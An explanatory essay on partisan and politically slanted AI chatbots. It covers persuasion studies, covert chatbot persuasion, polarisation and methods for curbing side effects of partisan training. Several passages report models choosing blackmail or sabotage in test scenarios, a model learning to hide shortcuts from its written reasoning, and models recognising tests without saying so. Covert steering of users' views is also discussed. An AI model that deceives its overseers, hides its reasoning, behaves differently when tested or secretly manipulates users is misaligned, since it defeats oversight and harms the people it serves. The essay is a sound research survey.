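The effect is larger when the model is used to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rate their agreement again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

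| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while a model limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people hardly noticed when claims were false. This is worrying if a party rewards its chatbot for votes, because a model can produce invented figures as fast as real ones. But the length limit also cut everything else the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that the claims were the cause.

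Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again after that time and found that the models' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged for people to talk about politics. A company that wanted to slant its chatbot secretly would have to wait for users to bring up a suitable subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to study this situation. They paid registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight weeks.

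One group used a chatbot instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The researchers also counted answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes, and found that eight weeks of covert argument gained 1 percentage point while the single open conversation gained 21. The margin of error on the 1-point gain runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the votes alone don't show that the covert arguments had any effect.

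The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never came across basic income.

The rarity of persuasive conversations can't fully explain why the covert effect was smaller. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations came entirely from those conversations, the effect on people who had them because of the experiment was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter,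 with a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably also explains part of the gap between 1 point and 21. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14 instead of 0.07. This group was not random, so the figure is only suggestive, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

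A smaller experiment within the same study is less reassuring. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave some of them a rosy view and the others a balanced one. The rosy version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. A hidden slant evidently shifts opinions much more when the user is already discussing the subject. A party's chatbot would therefore be most likely to sway people who come to it with political questions.

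Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did, and the number of messages they sent did not clearly fall. A hidden slant may therefore do little commercial harm, at least over eight weeks.

A slant could also reach people through AI writing tools, even if they never discuss politics with an AI. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored them.

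### When people think the chatbot is against them

An openly partisan chatbot avoids the problem of detection, but people distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured the effect of this distrust in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

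Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the view completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest one. In the transcripts, people who had read this warning wrote more and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it. The warning worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and no better on the strongest partisans.

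A party's chatbot would therefore probably lose some, but far from all, of its ability to persuade the other party's voters. The experiment did not test whether people find a chatbot more convincing when they think it is on their side. If they do, openly partisan chatbots would strengthen their supporters' views more than they weakened their opponents', and the gap between the two groups would grow. Politicians who call neutral chatbots biased could also make it harder for those chatbots to correct their supporters' false beliefs.

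The persuasion experiments otherwise provide little evidence about division. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against each user's existing view, as did ChatGPT in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. When that works, people on opposite sides move closer together. A partisan chatbot with an audience of loyal supporters would instead argue for what they already believe, and none of these experiments had people spend weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them.

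### More distance and less abuse on Reddit

The experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates rather than feelings about the other side. The closest evidence on feelings comes from *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people wrote online after ChatGPT appeared. It uses 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum.

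They scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those of members of Congress. Republicans are more likely to say "death tax", for example, and Democrats "estate tax". Other programs scored each comment's toxicity and hostility.

To estimate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers compared the three months before its release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier. Suppose average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.172 around the release, and from 0.174 to 0.173 around the same date in 2021. The estimated effect is

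(0.172 − 0.175) − (0.173 − 0.174) = −0.002

The subtraction removes changes that happen every winter. It doesn't remove anything else that was different about the winter of 2022.

Comments by liberal-leaning users moved about 0.003 to the left, and those by conservative-leaning users moved about 0.003 to the right. These shifts are tiny, but so many comments score near zero that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 and hostility by about 0.004. Ideological polarisation therefore seems to have risen, while affective polarisation seems to have fallen.

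Wang and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the growing distance. Replies that looked AI-written leaned towards the position of the post they answered. This softened some replies to opponents but strengthened agreement between allies by more. The shift was also concentrated among people who rarely commented, whose writing changed most in ways that suggest help from a chatbot.

This explanation depends on detecting AI-written text, and the detector seems unreliable. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data predate ChatGPT. The researchers counted the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, so that group must include many written by people. The before-and-after comparison doesn't use the detector, so the shift could be real even if the explanation is wrong.

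The timing is also a problem, because the United States held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release and none in the comparison year. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis using the election date, and then other dates, in place of the release date and found no similar growth in political distance. That makes the election a less likely cause of the growing distance, but people might still have become less abusive simply because the campaign had ended.

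The fall in hostility is also weak evidence of a fall in affective polarisation. Conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0055 when they replied to liberals and by 0.0058 when they replied to other conservatives. People who become equally more polite to everyone may still prefer their own side as much as before. Wang and colleagues warn that they can't tell from text whether anyone's beliefs or feelings changed. Their data end three months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had learned to use it.

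### Will people choose chatbots that agree with them?

One forecast is that conservatives will use conservative chatbots and progressives will use progressive ones, and that the two groups will drift apart. The precedent is American television, where most viewers in the 1950s and 1960s watched a handful of networks that carried much the same news. By 1998 there were 174 national cable networks, more than twice as many as six years earlier, and viewers could choose one that suited their politics. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, presents this change as one compelling explanation for America's polarisation. Grok and Gab's Arya could be the start of a similar split among chatbots.

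The forecast holds only if people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, and there is little evidence that they do. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning made people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions. Velez and colleagues' covert arguments reduced willingness to keep using the chatbot by 0.11. But both results concern a chatbot that was, or seemed to be, against the user. They suggest that people avoid a chatbot that opposes them, not that they would choose one that agrees with them over a neutral one. In the Stanford and Dartmouth survey, people preferred neutral answers to ones that matched their own party.

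These are also all stated preferences, and people may behave differently. Someone who says in a survey that neutral answers are best may still return to the chatbot that praises their opinions. A convincing experiment would give people free access to a left-leaning, a neutral and a right-leaning chatbot for several months, record which one they used, and compare these people with others who had no choice of chatbot.

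The split could also happen without anyone choosing it, if a single chatbot adapts its answers to each user's politics. ChatGPT's memory had a small effect before the midterms, which suggests that this adaptation has been limited so far.

### Or will everyone move towards the middle?

The opposite forecast is that chatbots will reduce polarisation because most people will use the same few, which favour moderate positions. In the Financial Times in March 2026, Burn-Murdoch argued that social media amplifies radical voices while chatbots do the reverse. Part of the argument is that radio and television were expensive to run, which gave experts and elites control over what people heard, whereas anyone can post on TikTok. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the term "technocratising", for a medium that spreads experts' views, to the writer Dan Williams earlier in March.

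Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots with tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society, and found that all of them steered people away from the most extreme positions. According to the news site Hvylya's summary of the results, Grok guided conversations to the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them to the centre-left.

Chatbots that pull their users towards different political positions can bring people at opposite extremes closer together and still push moderates apart. Suppose opinions run from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and that GPT moves its users halfway towards 4 and Grok moves its users halfway towards 6. A GPT user who starts at 0 ends up at 2, and a Grok user who starts at 10 ends up at 8, so the distance between them falls from 10 to 6. But if two people both start at 5, the GPT user ends up at 4.5 and the Grok user at 5.5. The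 overall effect depends on how many people start at the extremes and who uses which chatbot.

The analysis started from existing survey answers, so it shows which way chatbots push users but not how far users move. UnHerd (2026) called it "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. The persuasion experiments make the direction believable, since people tend to move towards the position of the model they talk to, but they also suggest that much of the movement fades.

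Agreement is not always an improvement. Mihm expects chatbots to bring back something like the shared news of the television age, and cites a Brennan Center report that chatbots disputed false claims of election fraud. The danger is groupthink, because models favour conventional wisdom over minority views, including some that later turn out to be right. Low polarisation can also be a sign of control. If everyone in a country used one chatbot that praised the government, opinions about the government might converge, which would look like a success in a study that measured only division.

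### How many people ask

How far either forecast comes true depends on how many people ask chatbots political questions, and so far few do. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterms. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of those who used chatbots for the elections, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

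Chatbot records also suggest that such questions are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Nearly 6% touched on politics and social issues more broadly.

The 8% probably understates how many people see political answers from AI. It covers only one election, and in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves a large minority who sometimes do. According to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), many more people will see AI answers about elections at the top of a Google search without having asked for them.

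If each of the 8% in the Pew figure had a conversation as persuasive as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, and every chatbot argued for the same side, opinion among all adults would shift by roughly 0.08 × 21, or 1.7 percentage points. If that shift faded as much as the effect in Britain did, about a quarter of a point would be left ten months later. A covert slant could reach everyone who uses a chatbot, about half of adults, but if it moved each of them by 1 point, national opinion would shift by about half a point.

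Shifts of this size could decide a close election, but they are small compared with the distance between the parties on most issues. If the 8% instead split between two partisan chatbots, each side's average could move up to 1.7 points away from the other's, widening the gap by up to 3.4 points. These figures err on the high side, because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move.

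## Reducing the side effects, and the case for and against openly partisan models

A party that wants a chatbot to defend its childcare plan probably doesn't want one that also excuses political violence or gives careless medical advice. Developers can try to prevent these side effects before, during and after training, but every method has a known way of failing.

### Previewing the change before training

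Graham and colleagues suggest few-shot prompting as a cheap way to preview the side effects of training. Before training, a developer can put a few of the planned training answers into the original model's instructions and see how its answers on other subjects change. About five examples are enough, and in their experiments it made little difference which five they drew. Where the examples shifted the model's answers on a subject, training usually shifted them further.

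They also tried the preview on data from two other experiments. In one, researchers had trained a model to claim that it was conscious, and it then expressed a set of related preferences 31.5% of the time on average. The preview gave 27.4%, while telling the model to play a conscious persona gave 82.3%, so example answers predicted the effect of training much better than a description of the character did.

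In the other experiment, training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned, but the preview showed no misalignment. Graham and colleagues treat this as the expected result, because examples in the instructions can't override safety training. Still, a developer who relied on the preview would have had no warning. The preview also failed on criminal justice, where putting right-leaning economics examples in the instructions moved answers in the opposite direction from training on them. An unwanted change in the preview is therefore a good reason to rewrite the training answers, but the absence of one is weak evidence of safety.

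### Mixing in general data

Training a model only on partisan answers about economics gives it no examples of how to answer anything else. Developers can add such examples by mixing ordinary helpful answers into the training set. Graham and colleagues retrained their two economics models with one ordinary answer for every partisan one.

The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed clearly from the original GPT-4.1 on all ten subjects outside economics. The right-leaning model differed clearly on only two of the ten. This may be because the general answers leaned slightly left, which would have pulled both models left. Training another copy on the general answers alone would test this.

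Adding far more general data may not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers with about 52,000 ordinary ones, Llama 2 still shifted substantially. Mixing could also weaken the positions the party wants to keep, so the developer has to test those too. The developer might do better to choose general answers on the subjects where the preview showed an unwanted change, such as balanced answers about prisons, but that wouldn't cover any subject the preview missed.

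### Measuring and steering a trait inside the model

In 2025 a group including Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. To find one for contempt, a developer has the model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to show contempt for opponents and once with instructions to respect them. The vector is the average activity during the contemptuous answers minus the average during the respectful ones.

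Suppose the model's activity consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and that they averaged (4, 5) for contemptuous answers and (1, 1) for respectful ones. The vector is then (3, 4), which has a length of 5. To score a new answer with activity (3, 2), the developer multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the length:

(3 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 3.4

By the same calculation, the average contemptuous answer scores 6.4 and the average respectful one 1.4, so the new answer is 40% of the way from the respectful average to the contemptuous one. Subtracting 40% of the vector from its activity would lower its score to 1.4, the respectful average.

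A developer can use such scores to monitor a chatbot, or to find training answers that are likely to make it more contemptuous. Subtracting the vector while the model writes can suppress the trait. The developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the added vector already supplies the contempt in the training answers, training builds less of it into the model.

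If most of the contemptuous answers used to build the vector come from imagined Republicans, the vector will partly represent Republican views, and subtracting it will weaken those views along with the contempt. Steering can also do other damage. Tam's partisan steering made Llama 3.1 8B invent a quotation, and Nadaf's method of blocking a reckless persona also stopped the model from learning its task. A party would need to check that its chatbot could still explain the childcare plan after steering.

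### Training on reasons

A developer can train the model on good conduct instead of suppressing a bad trait. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that such training worked much better when the examples explained the conduct. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

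| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

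The last row is the most impressive because its training examples were the least like the test. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training on situations like the test had improved the test score much more than it improved behavior elsewhere.

The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of reasons from the effect of quality. As the last step in producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so mediocre reasons helped little.

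Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, much as Tice and colleagues had done in pretraining. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reward training.

This suggests that a party should train its chatbot on some answers that explain why it admits an embarrassing childcare figure or refuses to mock the other side. But if explanations help good conduct spread, they may help partisan views spread too. Graham and colleagues' economics answers contained many arguments, and training on them changed the models' views on almost everything. A party might do better to explain the conduct at length and state the policies briefly, although nobody has tested this combination.

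A party that gives a chatbot a new name and personality might also make it behave worse. Claude Sonnet 4 made more misaligned choices when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct depended partly on the Claude character.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more cautious about this kind of training, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, give some reason for optimism. They had AI agents invent training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked in long conversations, on larger models and on a test the agents had not trained for, and they beat the methods of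 28 experienced human researchers. But the agents had good benchmarks, whereas developers have only rough measures of hostility to political opponents, such as the tone of sentences beginning "They are".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions to itself unless asked. Claude should also be willing to make the best case for most views on request, and should not sacrifice accuracy for balance. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults.

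OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2026 version groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these is explicitly political, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains "human agency" as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that secretly steers its users towards a party would violate that value.

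The more specific political rules go back to earlier versions of the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. It also lists two defaults, which are to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Both defaults are "user-level", so a user can tell the model to drop them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and reports that users can still override user-level rules.

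A user can therefore ask ChatGPT for a one-sided speech. OpenAI sets stricter limits on itself. In the *Model Spec* of October 2025, it promised that its own customisation of ChatGPT would never override anything ranked above a guideline, except to comply with the law. It encouraged outside developers to do the same but did not require it, as long as they followed its usage policies. A party that built a chatbot on OpenAI's models would have more freedom than OpenAI gives itself, though OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou's attempt to train a model on campaign speeches.

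Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Outsiders can check whether a model follows rules more easily than they can check its character, but the results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that teaching character and reasons may help in situations the rules don't cover. Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI reports that its models were close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

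### When a remedy hides the fault

A model's answers can improve while the cause of the problem remains. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 prompts. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, and referred to the American Civil Liberties Union as "we" in another completion. The chat model described both organisations from the outside and listed what they do.

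Tam then identified five features inside the models linked to partisan content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. They were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in the chat model. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still gave a balanced description. This is Tam's main evidence that later training disconnected the partisan content from the model's answers without deleting it.

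"Disconnected" may be too strong, because Tam had already made the same chat model write partisan text by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. That push changed the model's partisan score by 12 units, while pushing any single feature changed it by less than 1.5. The chat model may therefore need a harder push than the base model.

A model has to know what Republicans and Democrats believe to describe either side fairly, so keeping partisan knowledge is not a fault in itself. But that knowledge may surface too easily in its answers, and Tam suspects that a conversation which reveals the user's party could be enough to trigger this. A developer whose model answers anonymous questions neutrally should therefore repeat the test with users who have made their politics obvious.

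*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a clearer case of hiding. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. This partly taught the model to leave out evidence of its shortcuts. Shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

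The same thing could happen with a party's chatbot. Suppose its written reasoning includes "these waiting-list figures hurt the party, so I'll leave them out", and the developer penalises every such sentence. The model could learn to include the figures or to omit them without writing down why. The developer couldn't tell which had happened by reading the reasoning, and would have to check whether the figures appear in the answer.

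Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes methods that look inside the model more important.

One such method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put the activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. This matters for political testing because a model that recognises a neutrality test might give more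 balanced answers than it gives real users. But the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

### Should companies offer openly partisan chatbots?

No remedy is fully reliable, which raises the question of whether anyone should offer a partisan chatbot, even a clearly labelled one. The first argument for allowing it is that people should be free to choose one. They already read partisan newspapers and listen to canvassers, and nobody expects a party's leaflet to make the other side's case. A volunteer who has to defend the childcare plan at a public meeting would benefit from a chatbot that knows the plan and argues for it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI "that more people can access, understand, and help shape". OpenAI isn't arguing for partisan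 chatbots there, but political movements may be among those who want to help shape AI.

Labeling a chatbot as partisan is also more honest than hiding its slant, and no definition of neutrality satisfies everyone. The label gives the other side's voters some protection, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings did, but the party's own supporters could take it as a reason to trust the chatbot.

The third argument is about competition. If a few companies supply nearly all chatbots and their models share a slant, users have little to compare them with. When GPT picked almost only Democrats and Grok almost only Republicans, the contrast made each model's lean easier to notice. But companies also compete for attention, and El and Zou's simulated elections suggest that rewarding a model for winning an audience can make it more populist and perhaps less truthful.

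The main argument against partisan chatbots is that they could divide people further. Opponents and journalists can read a leaflet and answer it, whereas a chatbot can give every supporter a different argument in private, at a length no canvasser could match. Both the danger and the benefit grow with the number of people who want a partisan chatbot, so if few do, a ban would prevent little harm and take away little choice. Surveys so far suggest, though only weakly, that few people want one.

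A separate objection is that partisan models can pick up human faults along with the party line, and labeling them as partisan doesn't fix this. Someone who chooses a conservative chatbot for its views on tax has not agreed to racist claims about intelligence or to worse code. The label is also lost when a user copies the chatbot's text into a school essay or a post. The objection would be much weaker if developers tested for such faults and published the results, because it applies more to badly made partisan models than to partisanship itself.

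On this evidence, the case for a party's campaign tool is much stronger than the case for a general assistant with a party line. People who open a tool on the party's website know whose views they are getting, and they probably won't ask it medical questions, such as ones about insulin. The party may not need to train the tool. Graham and colleagues found that a few right-leaning examples in the instructions changed answers about economics nearly as much as training did, with less effect on most other subjects. A general assistant's slant also affects its answers about health, work and news, where users have less reason to expect it.

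None of the three arguments supports letting a government require every chatbot to follow its line. Users would then have no alternative, and no competitor could show them what their chatbot leaves out.

### Could a model keep the positions and lose the hostility?

The evidence suggests that the side effects could be reduced, at least in part. When Hu and colleagues removed both the praise of "us" and the criticism of "them" from partisan tweets, the model trained on the rest was about as mild as the original model. Michailidis and colleagues' personas became less contemptuous when the researchers deleted the personas' party identity, so it may help to tell a chatbot what the party wants without telling it that it is a "strong Democrat". But Graham and colleagues' dry economics answers still made GPT-4.1 more extreme when provoked, as did the balanced answers.

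A direct test would train four copies of a current chat model. Two would learn a party's positions, one from polite answers and one from hostile answers with the same content. The other two would learn equally firm opinions about something non-political, such as gardening methods, again in a polite and a hostile version. The researchers would then measure how often each copy insulted political opponents when discussing subjects absent from its training. The results might look like these invented ones:

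| Training answers | Polite | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Party positions | 4% | 20% |
| Opinions about gardening | 3% | 12% |

In this example, the positions alone add only 1 percentage point (4 − 3). Hostile wording adds 16 points to the political copy and 9 to the gardening copy, so it has a larger effect when combined with politics. A party could then avoid most of the problem by controlling the tone. If the polite political copy instead scored 15%, tone could not be the main cause, and the model would probably be drawing on associations it learned in pretraining between those positions and contempt.

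The politeness would count only if the copy's answers to new policy questions still matched the party's positions. The researchers should also include angry users and long conversations in the test, and repeat it with rival parties, since one party's positions may be more strongly linked to hostility than another's.

The researchers would need about 5,300 answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 4% from one of 3%. They would also need several training runs, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment can appear in one run and not in the next. Five runs of each copy would make 20 in all, and the computing would cost less than $6,000 at the price Rozado paid to train RightWingGPT.
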